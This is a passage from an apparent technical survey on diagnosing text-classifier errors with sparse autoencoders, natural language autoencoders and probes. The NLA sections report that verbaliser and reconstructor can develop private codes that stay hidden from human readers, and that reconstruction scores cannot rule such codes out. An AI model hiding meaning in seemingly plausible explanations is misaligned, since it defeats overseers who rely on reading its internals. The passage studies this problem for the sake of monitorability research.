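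Nobody can study 6,144 features one by one, so the tool ranks them. For each feature, it collects the articles in which at least one token activates it and draws up a confusion matrix, a table of predicted labels against true labels. The user then chooses a type of error. For articles predicted as Business that are truly Sci/Tech, the tool ranks each feature by

articles with the feature that have this error / all articles with the feature

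The user can also choose "any" or "different" in place of a label. For example, "predicted Business, true label different" finds features associated with wrong Business predictions, whatever the true label. For each feature, the tool shows the passages where it is strongest, its confusion matrix and how the predicted probabilities vary with its strength. The user can type a new text to see whether it activates the feature.

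Rare features can reach the top of this ranking by chance. Suppose 2% of all articles have the chosen error. A feature that occurs in 20 articles has an error rate of 15% or more if at least three of them have the error, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. Among 1,000 features this rare, about seven would reach that rate without any connection to the error. SAEfarer helps by showing how often each feature is active, but a promising feature still needs checking on new articles. Even then, the ranking shows only a correlation. A "software" feature might rank highly because many of the misclassified articles are about software companies, even if the classifier didn't rely on it.

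Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the AG News model for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful, but their most common requests were for more context, because the tool showed only a few tokens around each activation. For some features with high error rates, the classifier's errors seemed reasonable, and the students could not tell from a snippet whether the classifier or the gold label was wrong. A snippet copied into the test box also did not always activate the feature in the same way, because the rest of the article had influenced the original activation.

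Most of the students wanted to see all the features active in a given text, which someone explaining a single error would also need. Some doubted the SAE itself because certain features had no clear meaning or behaved unpredictably on test sentences. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The pilot assessed usability, so it does not show whether SAEfarer leads people to the true causes of errors.

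### Training an SAE for the classification task

An SAE that covers every token has many features unrelated to the label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which is designed to focus on features relevant to the task. It uses one vector per text, so each feature describes a whole text. The vector comes from BERT's opening [CLS] token or, in a generative model, from the token just before the label. In a language model fine-tuned on AG News, features included "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". Training takes between 10,000 and 100,000 texts.

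ClassifSAE trains a small classifier together with the SAE. The classifier predicts the language model's label using only a reserved set of SAE features, so information relevant to the label tends to collect in those features, and the others can help with the rest of the reconstruction. Another loss term limits how many texts can activate the same feature, because without it some features were active in much of the dataset and overlapped heavily. Training the classifier on the model's own predictions rather than the gold labels suits error analysis, because the features also have to account for the model's mistakes.

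To test whether the features retain enough information, Le Bail and colleagues replace each hidden representation with its reconstruction. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same. A high score can hide changed predictions on the texts the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is right on 94% of texts, an SAE could preserve every correct prediction, change every wrong one, and still have a recovery accuracy of 94%. Calculating recovery accuracy separately for the misclassified texts would reveal this.

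They also remove features one at a time and measure how much the predictions change. Averaging over all texts makes a rare feature seem unimportant, so they also average over only the texts that activate it. Across seven language models and four datasets, ClassifSAE ranked second among the methods they compared in how much its features affected predictions. Its features were more coherent, and it took up to 83% less time to train than HI-Concept, an earlier method.

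However, one of their two measures of coherence is the Sentence-BERT similarity between the texts that activate a feature. This probably favours features that track topics. A negation feature, which is needed to explain the toy error, would be active in texts on many different topics and could score badly even if it detected negation perfectly.

Removing a feature can also give a false result if the reconstruction was incomplete. Take the SAE with k = 1 that keeps only "good" for the vector (1, 1), together with the refitted head, which gives sentiment a weight of 1 and negation a weight of 2. The original score is 3. Removing "good" from the reconstruction leaves (0, 0) and a score of 0, as if "good" had been the whole reason for the positive label. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a better edit, which applies the change to the original vector:

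h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the list of strengths after the edit. The result is (0, 1), with a score of 2, so the label stays positive. This correctly shows that the refitted head relied mostly on the negation. This kind of experiment is a harder test of a feature than prediction. Even in prediction, the apparent advantage of SAE features over ordinary probes shrinks when researchers use stronger baselines.

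### Features that change with the random seed

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same vectors equally well from different features. The table compares the SAE described above, now with k = 2, to one that replaces the feature for "not" with a feature for "not bad", which adds (−1, 1) to the reconstruction.

| Text | Vector | SAE with a "not" feature | SAE with a "not bad" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| good plot | (1, 0) | good 1 | good 1 |
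| not bad | (−1, 1) | bad 1, not 1 | not bad 1 |
| not good at all | (1, 1) | good 1, not 1 | good 2, not bad 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct all six toy texts exactly. A sparsity penalty would favour the SAE with a "not bad" feature, because it needs only one feature for each training text. But it describes the misclassified complaint as twice the "good" feature plus the "not bad" feature, which could lead an engineer to look for praise that the complaint doesn't contain.

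Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how common this problem is. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any feature in that SAE. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

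Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and they responded more to spelling and punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of the vector space in each run. The SAEs had found the same information but divided it into features differently, as in the toy example.

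For error analysis, it therefore makes sense to train several SAEs and give more weight to features that recur. Discarding the rest could be a mistake, because misclassified texts often contain rare expressions, and rare features are the least stable. If several unstable features seem relevant to an error, removing them together is a fairer test than removing each separately. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the most stable features of several runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. An SAE trained on a single classification dataset learns from far fewer examples than theirs did, so its features could be less stable.

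### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA removes the need to name features, because its intermediate form is already in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for the Claude models of their company, Anthropic, and for several open models. Each NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces the vector of a placeholder token, and writes an explanation of the activation.

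The other copy, the reconstructor, processes this explanation without access to the activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads short passages and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

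The next stage needs no written examples. The verbaliser samples several explanations z of each activation h, and each one earns a reward based on how well the reconstructor, AR, can use it:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Reinforcement learning then makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. As with SIFT, ordinary gradients cannot pass through the choice of words. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from the explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the first stage. In early runs that skipped the first stage, some explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

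The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The FVE can be high even when the explanations omit what matters most for a classifier's error. In the five toy training texts, the average squared distance from the mean vector is 2.32. Suppose the explanations describe sentiment exactly but never mention negation. The only reconstruction error is then on "not bad", so the average error is 0.2 and the FVE is 0.91. The omission barely lowers the FVE because negation is rare in these texts. Real NLAs first rescale every activation to the same length, but the same thing can happen.

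An NLA generates a paragraph for each activation, usually about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 50-token review would produce about 25,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What NLAs have helped to find

One case study comes close to explaining a classifier's error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began, as if the user were a native speaker of it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they later traced the spurious association to examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

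They also edited explanations to change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the NLA's explanation suggested that the couplet would end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although the method succeeded only about half the time. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone because the model's output changed in the predicted direction.

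Explanations can also contain information that a model fails to use when asked directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few activations from the text than when given the text itself. An NLA might similarly reveal a negation that a classification head ignores.

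Many details in NLA explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims.

### Good reconstructions from false explanations

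Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, however, an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. They also used a language model to check claims from four NLAs released by Anthropic against the source text. It classified between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted.

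The explanations were still informative. A language model given only the explanations answered classification questions about the source texts with 79% to 86% accuracy. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained several other, made-up names, including "Kristopher Ellis", but it did convey that the text was revealing someone's real name. This would be enough to classify the topic, but not to work out why a classifier had failed on this particular name.

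Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes clearly affected the reconstruction, across 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. This is a lower bound because the test misses many real effects. Still, paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, whereas hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist.

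Dingeto found a second problem using artificial texts, where the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, this wording lost most of its effect, but true claims kept theirs. Trying a second reconstructor is therefore a useful way to check an NLA for private codes. The original researchers looked for such codes by paraphrasing and translating the explanations, and found little sign of them in Claude's NLAs.

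*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Suppose a verbaliser swapped "good" and "bad" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Every score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanations would get the sentiment backwards. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA's training with implausible explanations. That NLA reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as a normal one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

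Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it, and this distinction applies even to an NLA with no private codes. For example, the description "The text contains praise and a negation" is enough to rebuild the toy vector (1, 1). Adding "and the classifier treats the negation as emphasis" would make the description false, but the reconstruction would get worse only if the added words changed the estimated vector.

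Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation changed the rhyme, and Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word picks out a state that affects the output. But they point out that the evidence for this comes from changing the model's activation and observing the result, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description of the same state. This seems right, so although NLAs can still be useful, their explanation of an error is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the classifier.

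### Proposed improvements

One proposal is to change the reward, because a standard reconstructor must output a single estimate, and useful information doesn't always improve that estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single estimate doesn't change.

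Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between left and up, knowing that the answer is left or right now helps a great deal. The table compares the two methods on the same three models. Accuracy is how often a language model answers classification questions correctly from the explanations alone.

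| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims with almost no change in accuracy. Even so, most of its claims remain unsupported.

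Bazzani and Mossing instead gave the verbaliser more information. Their version for Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions. They also added 50 final rounds of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

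Results improved on most tests, but one of the exceptions matters for error analysis. In this test, a language model had to judge from an explanation whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and the changes to the NLA made no clear difference. During the first 100 rounds of training, the NLA got better at identifying a book's period or a relevant mathematical technique, but then got worse, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Using many layers also has a drawback for error analysis, because the explanation no longer shows at which layer a piece of information was available.

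Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, changes how the model under study is trained, using small linear predictors to help keep chosen properties easy to read from its activations. On the artificial texts, new NLAs then stated these properties correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but almost never did so without RECAP. An engineer could train a classifier this way to keep negation readable, but as with the neighbour vote, the explanations would describe the new classifier rather than the one that failed.

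### Comparing a misclassified text with its control

No published study seems to have used an NLA to explain a text classifier's errors. The procedure here combines steps that researchers have tried on other tasks. It requires a classifier built on a language model that can generate text, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of that model. BERT would not work without a different kind of verbaliser.

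If the classifier is a fine-tuned version of a model that already has an NLA, the engineer may be able to reuse that NLA. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. After light fine-tuning, the FVE generally held up for the Qwen and Gemma models, but for Llama-3.3-70B it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning task. The NLA was unusable on a version of Qwen that had been heavily retrained on code. Fine-tuning also changed activations three to five times as much on task-related prompts as on neutral ones. The engineer should therefore measure the FVE on the classifier's own texts before reading any explanations.

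The next step is to choose which activations to explain. The last token is a natural choice because a linear head usually takes its vector from there, but the NLA works at an earlier layer than the head and may miss later changes. It is safer to include the words that seem to matter as well, using matching positions in both texts, because a single position can easily be uninformative. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalisers to twelve models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and the explanations named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions.

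For each position, the engineer samples several explanations of the misclassified text and of its control, then shuffles them so that a reader doesn't know which text each one describes. The reader lists the claims that recur for one text but not the other and checks them against both texts. If the misclassified text is "not good at all" and its control is "not fun at all", an ideal NLA's explanations would mention negation for both texts and praise only for the misclassified one.

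The verbaliser can also describe the difference between two activations directly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested it on combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected word is "queen". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The toy error minus its control is (1, 0), which an ideal verbaliser would describe as praise. Subtracting its other control, "good plot", instead gives (0, 1), or negation, which has no effect on the score, so a correct description of a difference can still be irrelevant to the error.

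NLAs are also weakest on closely matched texts. Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader choose the true account of a conversation from several candidates. A gain of 0% means the explanations help no more than explanations of other conversations, and 100% means the reader always ranks the true account first. When the false accounts described different conversations, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 58% to 74%. When they differed from the true account in only one or two claims, a language model acting as the reader gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same reader gained 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself instead of an explanation.

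Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could find this in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. The classifier may therefore represent two texts differently even when their explanations don't differ.

The final step is to edit an explanation and see whether the label changes. For the toy error, removing "praise" from an ideal explanation changes the label and removing "negation" does not, which is equivalent to the earlier intervention on the vector. With a real classifier, the engineer should repeat the experiment with random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction can change the label.

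## Training probes and testing whether the classifier uses what they find

A probe tests a single claim that an engineer already has in mind, such as "this vector records a negation", whereas an NLA produces many claims to check. The probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from the hidden representation, and its accuracy measures how well the claim holds across many texts. The result applies to one property at one layer. Probes need little compute but require texts labelled for the property.

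A probe can find a property that the classifier doesn't use, and the most common mistake is to assume otherwise. The toy classifier, for example, records "not", but this doesn't affect the label. Explaining an error with a probe therefore takes two experiments, one to test whether the property is present in the vector and another to test whether it affects the label.

### Training a probe, step by step

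In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe as

g : fₗ(x) → ẑ

where fₗ(x) is the hidden representation of text x at layer l, and ẑ is the predicted value of the property. The model f stays frozen, so training the probe changes nothing in the classifier.

The engineer first chooses a property that may explain the error, such as whether the text contains a negation. Nearest neighbours, word patterns and NLA explanations can all suggest candidates. The engineer then labels a set of texts for that property. Across these texts, the property should vary independently of the classifier's labels. If most of the texts with a negation are complaints, a probe for negation can score well by detecting complaints instead.

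Next, the engineer runs the texts through the classifier, stores the vectors from every layer and trains a separate probe on each layer, often using logistic regression. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used logistic regression on language models working through arithmetic problems in which the researchers had replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. At each layer, they tried both the last token's vector and the average of all the tokens' vectors, because the information might be spread across the text. For a BERT classifier, the natural place to start is the vector at the opening marker.

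Goel and colleagues also kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a probe can succeed by recognising a near-copy of a training text. This made almost no difference in their case, but "not good at all" and its control "not fun at all" should stay together for the same reason. Training each probe several times also helps. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that the same probe's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions.

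The last step is to compare the probe's accuracy on the misclassified texts with its accuracy on matched texts that the classifier gets right. Lower accuracy on the errors suggests that the classifier retains less information about the property in those texts, and the first layer with a gap is where to look for the loss. If accuracy is equally high on both, the classifier has probably kept the property, and the head is the most likely source of the errors. Low accuracy on both is hard to interpret because the probe itself may be inadequate.

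Small samples make this comparison unreliable. If a probe is right on 34 of 40 errors and 38 of 40 controls, the gap is ten percentage points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

In the toy example, the linear probe with the widest margin on training texts A to E detects a negation when the second coordinate is above 0.5. It detects "not" in both the misclassified text, (1, 1), and the control "not fun at all", (0, 1). The classifier therefore kept the negation in both texts, so a lost negation cannot explain the error.

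### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task with random answers. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising the tag of each word. They define

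selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Using a much smaller hidden layer helped prevent this memorisation, but dropout, a popular method for doing so, did not reliably help.

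Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% compared with 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 compared with 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks. An engineer who uses probe accuracy alone to find the layer where an error arises could easily pick the wrong one.

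Two papers criticise this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control is unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, although another test had ranked it the best. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random tags. That doubt seems right, since a vector that identifies the word makes it easy to look up the word's tag.

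Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, which is what most explanations of a text classifier need. A recent adaptation may help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate hidden states that help a model recover the right answer from those that don't. Earlier positions in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

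The engineer could shuffle the negation labels among reviews with the same predicted label. A probe that had only learned to detect unfavourable reviews would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how much data a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this with the minimum description length principle, which Premise also uses to choose word patterns. Suppose two people have the vectors, but only one has the property labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, n labels with K possible values take n log₂ K bits. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter.

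The receiver needs the probe too, and the online code provides it without sending any weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels in full. Both people train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pⱼ is the probability from the probe trained on blocks 1 to j.

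If 1,000 reviews labelled for negation are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600, the labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. The second block takes 46 bits if the first probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The third takes 26 bits if the second probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.97, for a total of 172. If another layer's first probe gives each correct label only 0.6 but its second also reaches 0.97, the total is 347 bits. Both layers end with equally good probes, but the property is much easier to learn from the first layer.

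Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but their code was longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was longer in all ten.

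Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy is another useful control. In a separate part-of-speech experiment, randomising the weights above ELMo's word vectors lowered a probe's accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The difference was clearer in the code length, which grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### A baseline that uses only the text

The simplest control is to train another classifier to predict the property directly from the words:

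gain = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the text-only classifier

The frozen classifier computes its vector from the text, so the vector cannot hold more information about the property than the text does. A positive gain means the classifier has made the property easier to read, but if the gain is near zero, the probe may only be detecting which words were in the text.

Searching for "not" is a strong baseline for detecting negation. Testing whether a real classifier represents more than the word itself requires texts in which "not" and negation don't occur together. "Not only good but moving" contains "not" without taking back the praise, while "hardly good" is a negation without "not". In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used a related safeguard, dividing their data so that the words that revealed a property, such as particular verbs for tense, never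 occurred in both the training and test texts.

### Probing for facts that a model omits

*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024) is the clearest example of probing for the source of failures, although the task was to write text rather than classify it. Faille, Gatt and Gardent fine-tuned BART, which has an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output, to express short lists of facts in English. The model sometimes omitted or distorted facts. Given a list that placed Nurhan Atasoy's residence in Istanbul and in Turkey, it left out Turkey and changed the name to "Guran Ataturk". Annotators marked omissions and distortions in 12,886 texts.

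The first probe has no trainable parts. Faille and colleagues replaced one item in the input with a marker for an unknown word and measured how similar the encoder's average vector was to the original. If replacing an omitted item changes the vector less than replacing a mentioned one, the omitted item left a weaker trace. Replacing the omitted item changed the vector less in 68% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was only 52% for categories of items absent from the fine-tuning data, and 44% for distorted items.

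In the same test on "not good at all", replacing "at all" leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, so the cosine similarity is 1. Replacing either "not" or "good" gives a similarity of 0.71. The test shows that "at all" left no trace in the vector, but it cannot show that the head uses "good" and ignores "not".

The second probe was a small neural network. It took the vector for the whole input and the vector for one item, and predicted whether the output would mention that item correctly. The table gives its F1 score for detecting failures, along with two controls.

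| | Omissions | Distortions | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression on features of the input | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The random-label control is fairly easy to beat. Most items were mentioned correctly, so a probe that learns nothing can predict "mentioned" every time, which gives an F1 of 0. The baseline in the last row is more informative. It uses 12 features, such as where an item first occurs in the list and how often, and nothing from inside BART. It does far worse than the probe on omissions but comes close on both kinds of failure together, so much of the probe's success in the combined case might come from simple facts about the input. The comparison is approximate because the two rows come from different test splits.

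Two further tests strengthen the result for omissions. When Faille and colleagues randomised the encoder's weights, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) fell from 0.77 to 0.49, about chance. With the original weights, the probe scored 0.74 on items that some texts mentioned and others omitted, so it had not just learned which items BART tends to leave out.

Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder is responsible for some of the lost information. They also found that four ways of choosing the output words led to largely the same omissions, which makes the choice of words a less likely cause. But they did not test whether strengthening an item's trace would bring back the missing fact, so a weak trace could accompany an omission without causing it.

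### Probes that predict the error itself

A probe can also learn to predict whether the classifier is wrong, which removes the need to name a property. Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) did this with image classifiers in *Probing Network Decisions*. They trained a small network to label each image a hit or a miss from the vector just before the head. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 on handwritten digits and between 0.84 and 0.86 on three harder sets.

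These scores make the probe look more useful than it would be in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct classifications would also accept 69% of the errors. On a set of clothing images, the probe was right 92.30% of the time, but labelling every classification correct would have been right 92.86% of the time.

Joung and colleagues found that the probe had mostly learned to track uncertainty. The classifier gave its chosen label a lower probability on images that the probe classified as misses. The probe is therefore useful for deciding which outputs a person should check, but the classifier's own probabilities might work as well, and the experiments don't compare the two. The probe also doesn't help with confident mistakes, which are often the puzzling ones.

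A probe that predicts errors can identify texts to distrust without explaining the errors. For the toy classifier, a probe that flags every text with a second coordinate above 0.5 would catch the errors on "not bad" and "not good at all", but it would also flag "not fun at all", which the classifier gets right. The engineer would still have to work out that the coordinate stands for negation.

To investigate why the classifier failed, Joung and colleagues used an image generator to alter digits until the probe gave them a higher probability of being hits. The classifier then gave the right label to 86.67% of the misclassified digits that the probe had flagged, even though the method never used the true labels. The changed strokes suggest what caused the errors. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 images. A similar method for text would also have to deal with the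 nonsense that SIFT's rewrites often contained.

A probe can detect a condition that leads to errors without predicting which texts the model will get wrong. Goel and colleagues' probes detected a corrupted earlier answer with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants they tested, and above 0.91 even when the type of corruption was missing from the probe's training data. But among the corrupted problems, the same probes did not predict which ones would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

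Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect corruption, not failure, so the models' vectors may still contain signs of a coming failure. The result shows why an engineer should test for both. A probe might detect negation perfectly in a set of film reviews and still fail to separate the negated reviews that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

### Present, usable and used

A property is present if some function of the vector can recover it. It is usable if a head of the classifier's type could combine it correctly with the rest of the vector. It is used if the predicted label depends on it. In the toy classifier, negation is present but not fully usable, and it is not used.

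As noted earlier, a linear head cannot correctly classify every combination of "good", "bad" and "not". Four inequalities prove this for any choice of weights. Suppose the head gives each text the score a·s + b·n + c, where s is sentiment, n is negation, and a, b and c can be any numbers. A score above 0 still means positive.

| Text | Vector | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | a + c > 0 |
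| bad | (−1, 0) | −a + c ≤ 0 |
| not good | (1, 1) | a + b + c ≤ 0 |
| not bad | (−1, 1) | −a + b + c > 0 |

Adding the requirements for "good" and "not bad" gives b + 2c > 0. Adding those for "bad" and "not good" gives b + 2c ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no linear head can classify all four texts correctly. Yet one linear probe can read sentiment from these vectors perfectly, and another can read negation. The vectors contain all the information needed for the right answer, but a linear head cannot combine it correctly.

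Zhou and Srikumar's DIRECTPROBE automates this kind of check. It merges texts with the same label into clusters, as long as a flat boundary can still separate each cluster from those with other labels. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can fit the data. The four toy texts form three clusters for two labels, so a linear head cannot fit them. On a task with 17 parts of speech, the vectors from BERT formed 17 clusters, while those from a large version of RoBERTa formed 1,487.

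A probe's fit to its training texts means little if there are few of them. In a space with 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 769 points in almost any arrangement into any two groups. An engineer who labels 300 reviews for negation can therefore expect a linear probe to fit them perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only the probe's accuracy on new texts is informative.

This distinction helps with the long-running disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports arguments for simple probes, which are less able to learn the task themselves, and for the most complex probe available, which gives the best estimate of the information present. To explain an error, it makes sense to match the probe's complexity to that of the part of the classifier that comes after the vector. A linear probe suits the last layer, which is followed only by a linear head. Layers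 that follow an earlier vector can combine its features in more complex ways, so a small network may be a fairer test of what they could use.

Even a usable property may play no part in the classifier's decision. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training models on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They also trained the same kinds of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both versions for tense. With one model design, the probe was right 82.79% of the time for the version trained on past-tense pairs and 82.93% for the version trained on ordinary pairs. The results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

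Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors in the same design instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Their models predate BERT, but the concern is probably greater for BERT, which learns a great deal about language before fine-tuning. A simple check is to run the same probe on the model before fine-tuning. If the probe does equally well, fine-tuning did not put the property in the vector.

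### Erasing a property to see whether the label changes

To test whether a classifier uses a property, researchers remove it from the hidden representation and run the rest of the classifier as usual. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with BERT's original task of predicting missing words, removing information such as parts of speech. How well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected the predictions.

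The method it used, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), begins by training a linear probe with weights w. It then removes the probe's direction from every vector:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the program repeats both steps until no linear probe does better than chance. For the toy classifier, w is (0, 1), and one round is enough to remove the negation coordinate. The table shows the scores from the original head and from the refitted head, which has weights of 1 and 2.

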